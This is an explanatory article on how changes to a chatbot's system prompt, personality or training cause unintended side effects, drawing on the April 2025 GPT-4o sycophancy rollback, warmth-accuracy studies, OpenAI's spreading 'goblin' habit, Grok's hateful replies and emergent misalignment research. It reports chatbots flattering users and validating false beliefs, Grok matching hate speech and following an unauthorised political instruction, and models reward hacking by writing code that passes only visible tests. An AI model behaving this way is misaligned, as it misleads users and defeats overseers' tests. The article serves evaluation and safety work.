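# Detecting unintended side effects of changes to a chatbot's system prompt or personality

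## What do providers change in a deployed chatbot, and what is a side effect?

A deployed chatbot is a language model that a company has released to the public, together with the instructions, settings and stored data used with it. Companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, keep changing their chatbots after launch. They rewrite the standing instructions, retrain the model to sound friendlier or answer more briefly, or add a choice of personalities. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four changes to the style of ChatGPT's everyday model between January and March 2026.

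An update of this kind can also change behaviour that the provider didn't intend to change. A chatbot made friendlier may start agreeing with false claims, and one made briefer may leave out a warning. To find such side effects, the provider has to compare the old and new versions on much more than the trait it meant to change. Some side effects appear only in long conversations. It helps to know first which parts of the product can change, because some take weeks to change and others minutes, and users will notice some changes and miss others.

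### The layers of a deployed chatbot

The most basic part of a deployed chatbot is the model's weights, the very large set of numbers the model uses to compute each next word. Pre-training on general text gives the weights their first values. Post-training then adjusts them to teach the model manner as well as competence. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Some signals measure correctness or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. How much OpenAI counts each signal relative to the others shapes the finished model's character. OpenAI often tests many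 small training adjustments separately and then merges them into one candidate model.

Retraining is the slowest change to prepare. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. Swapping one finished set of weights for another is much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI took two days to roll out a GPT-4o update and about 24 hours to restore the previous version after the new one flattered users. Other companies build on the model through an interface called the API, and the model name they call determines whether they notice a swap. In March 2025 OpenAI put a new GPT-4o into ChatGPT and an API model named chatgpt-4o-latest at the same time, and planned to bring the improvements to a dated API model some weeks later. A developer who had chosen an older dated model would have seen no difference.

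The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's messages. Editing it is the quickest way to change a chatbot's behaviour because the model does not need retraining, and the provider can reverse an edit by restoring the earlier text. When a model update caused problems in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the prompt late on a Sunday night as a stopgap, then began restoring the old model on Monday. Even a short edit can affect many people. In January 2026, OpenAI used one to make the default personality of its GPT-5.2 Instant model more conversational. Users do not normally see the prompt, so they learn of an edit from release notes or from the chatbot's answers. Developers using the API normally write their own system prompts, so an edit to ChatGPT's prompt does not affect their products.

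A personality setting is a style that the user selects or receives by default. ChatGPT's menu offers several base styles and further controls for traits such as warmth and emoji use. A provider can build a style with a system prompt, post-training or both, and how quickly the style can be changed depends on which method was used. Users may well overlook a revision to the default style, although they notice a style they have just picked.

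Memory is the set of facts about a user that the product saves and adds to later conversations. The provider sets the rules for saving them, which the April 2025 update also changed, but the saved facts differ for each user. A tester with a new account therefore talks to a different chatbot from the one a daily user has after a year. Restoring the old rules would not by itself delete facts saved under the new ones. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

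Product settings control how long a model reasons before answering, which tools it has, and which model receives a given message. A provider can change them quickly and, once someone notices a problem, undo the change just as quickly. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time for two of ChatGPT's thinking levels, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened a third level, Extended, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. Model names do little to reveal such differences. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), chat users in ChatGPT received a newer version of GPT-5.6 Sol than users of the model with the same name in Codex, the company's coding tool.

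### Side effects, regressions and slow failures

A side effect is a change in behaviour that the provider did not intend when it made an update. OpenAI meant to shorten the Standard level in January 2026, but the shorter Extended level was a side effect. The two changes would have felt much the same to a user, and only a record of what OpenAI intended can distinguish them. This is a good reason for a provider to write down the intended effects of an update before release.

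Many side effects are harmless, and some are welcome. A behavioural regression is a side effect that makes the chatbot worse by a standard the provider already holds. OpenAI's main standard is its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The flattering GPT-4o was therefore a regression by OpenAI's own standard.

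The standard used to judge a chatbot's behavior can also change. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec against language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the chatbot. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI rebuilt the document a year later and dropped most of the style rules. A drift in formatting that broke a rule in September 2026 might no longer break one in November, so anyone who calls a change a regression should be able to name the edition of the standard it fails.

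A slow conversational failure is harm or error that builds up over many turns or sessions, though each answer may look acceptable on its own. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April 2025 update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Such a failure is a side effect of an update only if the older version would have done better in the same situation. Otherwise the fault predates the update, and a rollback will not remove it.

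Some other problems resemble side effects but need a different response, such as an intended change that users dislike. OpenAI met a backlash when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025. In *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, Heath quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that "not continuing to offer 4o, at least in the interim, was a miss". OpenAI replaced the model deliberately, so a test for unintended changes would have had nothing to flag.

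An infrastructure fault is a misconfiguration in the systems that run the model. For example, a server might cut off the start of long conversations or send messages to the wrong model. The weights and the prompt may be unchanged, in which case restoring last week's prompt won't fix the problem and engineers have to repair the systems.

Results can also vary at random. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, so one unchanged version can give two different answers to the same question, and OpenAI warns in its system cards that evaluation scores vary somewhat too. An error in the test can also change the scores of a model that has not changed. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the scores it had published for its GPT-6 Astra model on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

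### An invented edit: "be warmer and more concise"

Suppose a provider adds this line to its system prompt to make the chatbot's wording friendlier and its answers shorter. If users then complain that the answers are too short, the change is unpopular, but this isn't a side effect because the provider intended to shorten the answers.

The chatbot might stop using headings and bullet points even though nobody asked it to. This side effect would be harmless, because prose suits a warm, brief reply and no rule requires bullets.

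A user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day. The old version gave the limit and warned that many cold remedies contain the same drug, which makes it easy to take a double dose. The new version gives the same limit and wishes the user a quick recovery, but omits the warning. This omission is a regression that a reviewer can spot at once by comparing the two answers.

The last case develops over three weeks, as a user writes to the chatbot about a sister who has grown distant. At first the user is hurt, then suspicious, and eventually certain that the sister is turning the family against them. Every reply is kind and short. At some point the old version would have added two sentences asking what else could explain the sister's silence. The new version never does, and by the fortieth turn it is helping to draft a letter that breaks off contact. No single reply contains a false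 statement or obviously bad advice, so a reviewer has to read the whole conversation to see what is missing. The reviewer also has to run the old prompt through the same story, because the old version might have helped draft the letter too.

OpenAI made a partly similar change on 29 October 2026, but pushed the tone in the opposite direction. It updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free version, to give more concise answers with less flattery. Plus and Pro subscribers get the new version only after they use up their message quota, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) gives the results from OpenAI's own safety report. Average answer length fell by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. The new version made more factual errors than its predecessor of three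 weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its HealthBench score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because longer answers have more chances to collect points, so shorter answers alone probably don't explain the drop. On a separate mental-health test, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the older version's standard error was similar, a gap that wide would rarely occur by chance.

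These figures do not show that brevity caused the errors. Infobae gives no cause, and the update may have contained other changes. OpenAI published the lower scores on the day of release, so it evidently knew about them. They can still be a side effect, because a provider may foresee an effect it does not intend, judge it acceptable and release the update anyway. Outsiders can hardly check that judgement here because OpenAI's release note, according to Infobae, included no comparative results on flattery to weigh against the lower scores.

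### The ordinary sequence of release checks

OpenAI described its checks in May 2025, while explaining how the flattering version of GPT-4o had passed them. A candidate model first goes through offline evaluations, which use prepared or recorded inputs and expose no user to the new version. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Such tests measure what their questions cover and their scoring rules reward, so they would catch the missing paracetamol warning if someone had included a relevant question and awarded points for the warning.

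OpenAI said its experienced model designers also spend significant time talking to each candidate, a step it informally calls "vibe checks". People who know the Model Spec well can sense that a tone is off before anyone has written a test for it, and they would notice the warmer voice within minutes. But there are few such people, and someone has to decide how much their impressions should count against good scores. They are also unlikely to spend three weeks confiding in the candidate about a sister, as a user might.

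OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch. In 2025 they mainly tested for direct harm by a malicious user, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI was adding more tests for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. It also tested its most capable models for catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find weaknesses. The user with the distant sister is not malicious and asks for nothing forbidden, so that conversation falls largely outside what these evaluations tested.

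The last step was a small A/B test, in which a limited number of live users received the new version. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The test's great advantage was that, unlike the earlier checks, it involved ordinary people with their own problems. But it recorded only what those people liked and did, and someone who never learns that a warning is missing has no reason to press thumbs-down.

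OpenAI described this sequence for new models but did not say whether an edit to the system prompt alone, like the invented one, has to pass the same checks.

OpenAI has since changed the process in stages. In the same May 2025 post, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to add an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It also added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future releases, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described a method that replays recent real conversations and has the candidate model write the next reply. Unlike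 hand-picked hard questions, this method shows how the candidate behaves in ordinary traffic, but it generates only one reply per conversation and cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

By August 2026 OpenAI was also running long test conversations in which a language model plays the user and responds to whatever the candidate writes. These tests showed a statistically significant regression on self-harm for GPT-5.6 Sol, but live experiments showed no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. The decision is defensible because the simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and do not represent normal use. But the live result may be less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and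 a small experiment could easily miss a real deterioration in responses to so few messages.

The simulated conversations are long enough for a slow failure to develop, but OpenAI measures the share of individual replies that comply with its safety policies. The forty replies about the sister might all comply. A newer OpenAI benchmark comes closer to the problem. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, mental-health professionals advised on the benchmark, which covers everyday talk about relationships and stress and scores whether the chatbot asks the right questions.

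## Why does a small change affect behaviour it was not aimed at?

A language model uses the same weights to produce both the tone and the content of an answer, so training meant to change the friendly opening can also change the facts that follow it. A system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it is included in every conversation, so it can affect conversations its author didn't anticipate.

Experiments and incident reports support three explanations for side effects. The trait a provider wants may bring other traits with it, a reward given in one setting may change answers in others, and the model may apply an instruction more widely than its author meant. One update can involve all three.

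### A wanted trait can bring others with it

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), from the University of Oxford, is the most direct test. The researchers started with 1,617 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and donated to a public collection. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 answers in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal wording and validation, but to keep the exact meaning and facts. They checked 50 of the rewritten answers against the originals, then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. If style and substance were independent, this should have made the models friendlier without making them less accurate.

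People did rate the new models' answers as warmer. To measure accuracy, the researchers gave each warm model and its original the same questions from four existing tests, covering general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and disinformation such as conspiracy theories (part of a test called MASK). The warm models made more errors on all four. Their error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on TriviaQA to 8.6 on MedQA. Relative to the originals' error rates, the increase was about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average rise on any of the four tests, so 7.43 is a better estimate for plain questions.

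The increase in errors also depended on what else the user wrote. When the same questions came with a short personal remark expressing sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and admiration for the chatbot narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. Other versions of the questions included a false belief, such as a user asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. The original models sometimes accepted these suggestions too, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed emotion.

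The user with the distant sister is sad and increasingly sure of something that may be false, so these results are relevant to that invented conversation. They are only indirect evidence, though, because the experiment used single messages and questions with clear right answers. Ibrahim and colleagues also report early evidence that warm models are too quick to affirm users who ask for personal advice.

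Standard tests of knowledge, maths and refusals would have missed nearly all of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, except that the smallest model, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. All five refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Brevity explains little of the rise in errors. The warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers did contain slightly more errors. But after adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 6.99 points. This suggests that if a provider shortened "be warmer and more concise" to "be warmer", the edit could still do harm.

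Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training answers look like. The researchers therefore trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. The researchers concede that warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth, but the conversations and fine-tuning itself are unlikely to explain why the warm versions of these three models became less accurate.

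When the same three models kept their original weights and a system prompt told them to be warm, they also became less accurate, but the losses were smaller and varied more between models and tasks. Performance still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b when the user held a false belief. A prompt edit is easy to reverse, but it isn't necessarily the safer way to change a chatbot's tone.

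These figures come from the version that *Nature* published in April 2026. The July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), reported the same average of 7.43 points but included the cold control and the prompt test for only two models. The journal version added GPT-4o to both.

The main objection comes from Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (October 2026). In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, they argue that the experiment lacked a simpler control, a model trained on the same conversations with the answers unchanged. They rebuilt the training set at a larger size, 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on the unchanged answers did as much harm as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. A small DeepSeek-R1 model,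 for example, fell from 0.82 on the mathematics problems to 0.55 with the unchanged answers and 0.59 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage comes from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

The objection is serious for small models. It is weaker for the larger ones, because training them to be cold on the same conversations did little harm. Llama-8b, the model that lost general knowledge in the Oxford experiment, is the smallest of the five. Both groups could be right about the models they tested.

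A second experiment in the same paper weakens the claim in its title. Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the test tasks, and most of the losses disappeared. But the uniformly warm version of this set still lowered all three models' scores on MASK, which here measured whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states. The scores fell from 0.50 to 0.27, 0.31 to 0.22 and 0.68 to 0.55. Models trained on a version that kept the warm tone for emotional support, but was direct, firm or professional elsewhere, scored higher than the warm version in every case. On a separate test of sycophancy, uniform warmth did no measurable harm, but the models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before training, so they had little room to get worse.

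The group's prompt tests involved no retraining, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the results. With the Oxford warmth instruction, GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA dropped from 0.732 to 0.620. Llama-3.1-8B's score on a medical reasoning test halved, from 0.434 to 0.217, but its mathematics score rose from 0.390 to 0.646, perhaps because the long prompt led it to reason in steps. Limiting the warmth instruction to emotional matters avoided almost all of GPT-4o-mini's loss in mathematics and gave the model its best TriviaQA score. A provider therefore can't assume that a published figure for the loss in performance from warmth applies to its own chatbot, and has to measure the effect on its own model with its own wording.

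Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth brings agreement with it because models learn the pairing from people, who often soften the truth or avoid contradiction to protect a relationship. Human raters may add to this if they score a warm answer above a correct one. The experiment measured behaviour and not its origin, so it could not settle the matter, but the suggestion is consistent with work on the inside of models. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that warmth and sycophancy remained entangled even after a mathematical step meant to separate them.

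Whether a personality appears to increase sycophancy also depends on what it is compared with. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) describes tests in which 13 models played characters of varying agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, but most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none. A friendly personality could therefore be more sycophantic than a blunt one but less sycophantic than the current chatbot. Before an update, a provider needs to compare the new personality with the current chatbot.

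Warmth is the best-studied trait, but changing other traits has side effects too. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one at a time in three models, using methods that included system prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measured the effect on the other 23. The typical shift in an untargeted trait was about a quarter as large as the shift in the targeted one. Some links are easy to guess, such as the one between power-seeking and self-preservation, but others are counterintuitive. For example, fine-tuning models to be more cooperative made them less agreeable, more inclined to punish and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

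Hunter and colleagues also tried to forecast these shifts. Claude Opus 5.5 made forecasts from a description of the experiment, and these had a correlation of about 0.35 at best with the actual effects of fine-tuning (1 would be a perfect match in ranking). Fine-tuning other models for the same trait predicted the effects much better, at 0.71, and asking for the trait in a system prompt reached 0.58. Trying an update on a cheaper model is therefore more informative than reasoning about it. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the figures for single pairs of traits are less reliable than the overall pattern.

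The evidence conflicts on whether training a model for warmth weakens its refusals. The five warm models from Oxford refused harmful requests as before, but *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that generic warmth training made models less safe, and attributes this to an overlap between warmth and compliance inside the model. A provider that trains for warmth should not assume that its model will still refuse harmful requests just because another group's did.

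### A reward can spread beyond its setting

In reinforcement learning, a provider can apply a reward signal in only one setting, such as answers written under one personality's prompt, but the habit the model learns there may spread to other settings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened with a personality called Nerdy.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of ChatGPT's answers asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this alarming at the time, because the metaphors were harmless and no evaluation score had dropped.

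The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Its prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The prompt did not ask for goblins, and OpenAI thought it only partly explained the mentions.

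Mentions of goblins had grown from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was the cause. It used Codex to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the answers containing these words. Comparing answers to the same task helped separate the model's habit from users' interests. People who choose a nerdy personality may ask more often about fantasy games, which would raise a raw count of goblins even if the model had no habit of mentioning them.

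A third of the mentions still came from answers outside Nerdy, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. They remained far rarer without the prompt, but their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both conditions.

OpenAI thinks that its own training process then reinforced the habit. The reward made playful answers more likely, and some of those answers mentioned goblins. As the model wrote more of them, some ended up in the examples used for later fine-tuning, where the model learned from them again as ordinary good answers. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

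OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never had a Nerdy setting, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add a line to the instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex to suppress the mentions. Removing a personality setting therefore doesn't remove what the model learned while training for it.

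The audit makes the reward a very plausible cause, but OpenAI did not report training a second model without it, which would have been the decisive test. The company says only that the evidence "suggests" a transfer from Nerdy training. The case is still unusually clear because it involves one identifiable reward, whereas the GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several reward changes, and because the effect showed up in a word that anyone could search for. The same process could just as easily spread a habit of leaving out second opinions or warnings, which a simple word search would not find.

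Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the problem under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to mention goblins under a particular system prompt, then counted mentions of goblins under other prompts. They repeated this with 15 prompts and three further habits: shorter reasoning, sycophancy and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Habits learned under a bland prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while those learned under some of the more distinctive prompts mostly did not.

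Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character, which it shows when given no special instructions and which also influences every other role it plays. Training under a prompt that brings out something close to this default changes the shared character, and so changes every role. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state away from the default. The further a prompt moved it, the more the habit later stayed confined to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

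On this account, a prompt as distinctive as Nerdy should have kept the goblin habit mostly within that personality. It did not, perhaps because OpenAI reused goblin-filled answers in later training. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt much as it would with no prompt. When they then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt, the habit was only 5.6 percentage points more common there than under other prompts. Without the first step, the difference was 26 points. A provider that brings a personality closer to the default may therefore make habits it learns in the next round of training more likely to spread to other prompts.

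The group also found that they could contain a habit by penalising the model during reinforcement learning for drifting away from the answers of a reference character. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. We don't yet know whether this works at the scale of ChatGPT, whose models are far larger and go through many more training stages.

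### An instruction can reach further than its author meant

Each line of a system prompt applies to every conversation unless it names an exception, but people tend to write prompts with typical conversations in mind. In the invented edit from the previous section, "more concise" was aimed at rambling answers, but the model also applied it to a warning about paracetamol. Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested a prompt that said not to add unnecessary warmth, so that factual answers would stay direct. One model applied this so strictly that it gave too little warmth to people asking for emotional support.

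Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a notorious example. Users of the social network X can bring Grok into a discussion by tagging it. On 8 July 2025 it began to publish hateful replies, some under the name "MechaHitler". xAI later explained the cause in a statement, which the Dutch-language website *groks instructies* reproduces at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code around the chatbot had added a block of outdated instructions to what the model read. The model itself had not changed. Staff noticed the replies the next morning, and xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

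The block contained eleven instructions. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran what it called ablations, removing parts of the text and checking whether the behaviour changed. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) also quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last asked it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", without repeating what the post already said.

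A reviewer might have flagged the first of these instructions. The other two were under the heading "Formatting", and in a thread about football they would have made Grok sound natural. But in a thread full of hate speech, matching the tone means producing more hate speech. According to xAI, Grok prioritised fitting in with the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing, and in some cases set aside its core values to be engaging. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

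xAI's account is credible as far as it goes, since each of the three lines has an obvious route to the behaviour. But the company published no figures from its ablations. Outsiders can't tell whether one line would have been enough or whether the lines did harm only in combination. Nor can they tell why a line that called Grok "maximally based" (internet slang for being unapologetically oneself) escaped blame. xAI said that it normally tests Grok's prompt against the range of users found on X before a release. It did not say whether the outdated block had skipped those tests or passed them.

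Removing the instructions ended the incident, but not all of its effects. A week later, Willison (2025) quoted xAI on a separate fault in its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler". xAI edited the prompt again. Rolling back a prompt does not remove accounts of a chatbot's earlier failures from the public internet, where the chatbot can find them if it has web access.

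The Grok incident of May 2025 looked similar but had a different kind of cause. Grok had started posting about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, quoted by IT-Online, someone had altered the prompt on 14 May without authorisation, and the new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The instruction worked as written, and the failure was that someone could add it without authorisation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person got around xAI's review process. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had given a similar explanation for biased answers in February.

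The two incidents called for different safeguards. Testing the effect of each line would have helped in July, when ordinary-looking instructions had effects that xAI says it did not want. In May, a reviewer could have seen what was wrong from the wording alone, so xAI needed control over who could edit the prompt. It promised that control and said it would publish its prompts so that the public could inspect every change. But less than two months later, the July instructions came in through program code. Reviewing the prompt file gives limited protection if other software can add text afterwards, so a provider has to check the complete text that reaches the model.

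### Emergent misalignment

The most extreme known case of a narrow change with broad effects is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. According to Hunter and colleagues' summary, the models then behaved badly across a wide range of subjects unrelated to code. Other researchers produced the same effect with incorrect medical advice and with examples of reward hacking, according to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026).

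A popular explanation resembles the one for warmth. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and insecure code fits a malicious or subversive character better than a competent assistant. According to this account, set out in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuning on such code shifts the model towards malicious or subversive characters, and the rest of their behaviour follows. In support, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. By adjusting single features, they could make a well-behaved model misbehave and bring a misaligned one almost back to normal.

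Other findings fit this account less well. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions behaved harmfully and described themselves as harmful, but others behaved harmfully while identifying as well-aligned AI systems, which is odd if the model has simply taken on a villain's character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona and depends on how close a test question is to the training data in the model's internal representation. Closer questions got more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

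There are good reasons not to use these results to predict the effects of ordinary personality updates. The researchers deliberately chose harmful data, and the misalignment appears to depend on that harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* notes that harmless versions of the same datasets do not cause comparable misalignment, and a set of warm or concise answers is more like those harmless versions.

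The effect also depends on the training setup. Vetter and colleagues did not reliably get misalignment when they fine-tuned models on human-written texts about villains, but artificial question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did produce it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that one selection of 5% of the harmful examples led to a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection of the same size led to only 20%. Providers train on broad mixtures of data in several stages, and Hunter and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that very narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for more general ones. In the warmth experiment, which is much closer to a real personality update, the models gave more wrong answers to sad users but still refused harmful requests.

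Hunter and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on benign examples weakened a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on harmful examples did.

The research on emergent misalignment is more useful to a provider as a guide to where side effects may be missed. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in other data, or adding harmless training afterwards, removed misalignment from the results of general tests, but it still appeared when the prompts resembled the original training material. This result and Li and colleagues' finding on distance are reasons to test an update on conversations like those it was trained on, as well as on general questions. For a personality trained on emotional-support conversations, that means first checking how it treats people who are upset.

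## Why do user ratings and return visits miss slow failures?

A provider may hope that users will notice side effects its own tests miss. Satisfaction metrics, such as ratings and daily visits, measure what people like or return to. They cost little and cover far more situations than any prepared test. But in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o within days for flattering its users, even though it had scored well on these metrics. OpenAI had trained that version partly on the same kind of ratings.

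### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers this signal generally useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

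In a simplified example of how this can happen, a provider adds a second signal to a training score, which makes the first count for proportionally less. A slightly flattering answer may then lose a little on the first signal and gain more on the second, so training makes flattery more likely. Testing each change separately may miss the problem, because three changes may each push the model slightly towards agreement, and only their combined effect may be large enough for a tester to notice.

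OpenAI's offline evaluations of the finished candidate generally looked good, and the few users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, and it did not explicitly ask its expert testers to look for it. Some testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

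The new version reached all users on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It made its emergency prompt edit, then restored the old model.

Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after this edit. The old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" line had not caused the sycophancy, and other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. It had looked like the cause because an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had announced that the original prompt had "unintended behavior effects". A similar line did contribute to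 Grok's hateful replies that July, according to xAI. OpenAI's new wording was a temporary workaround for a fault in the model itself, so suppressing a behaviour with a prompt edit doesn't prove that the prompt caused it.

Besides the changes to launch decisions and hands-on testing described earlier, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its A/B tests, and be more critical of metrics that conflict with testers' impressions. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. The promise most relevant to slow failures was in its first statement, where OpenAI had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when it collects and uses feedback. The company didn't say how it would measure this.

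### What employees said about "HH"

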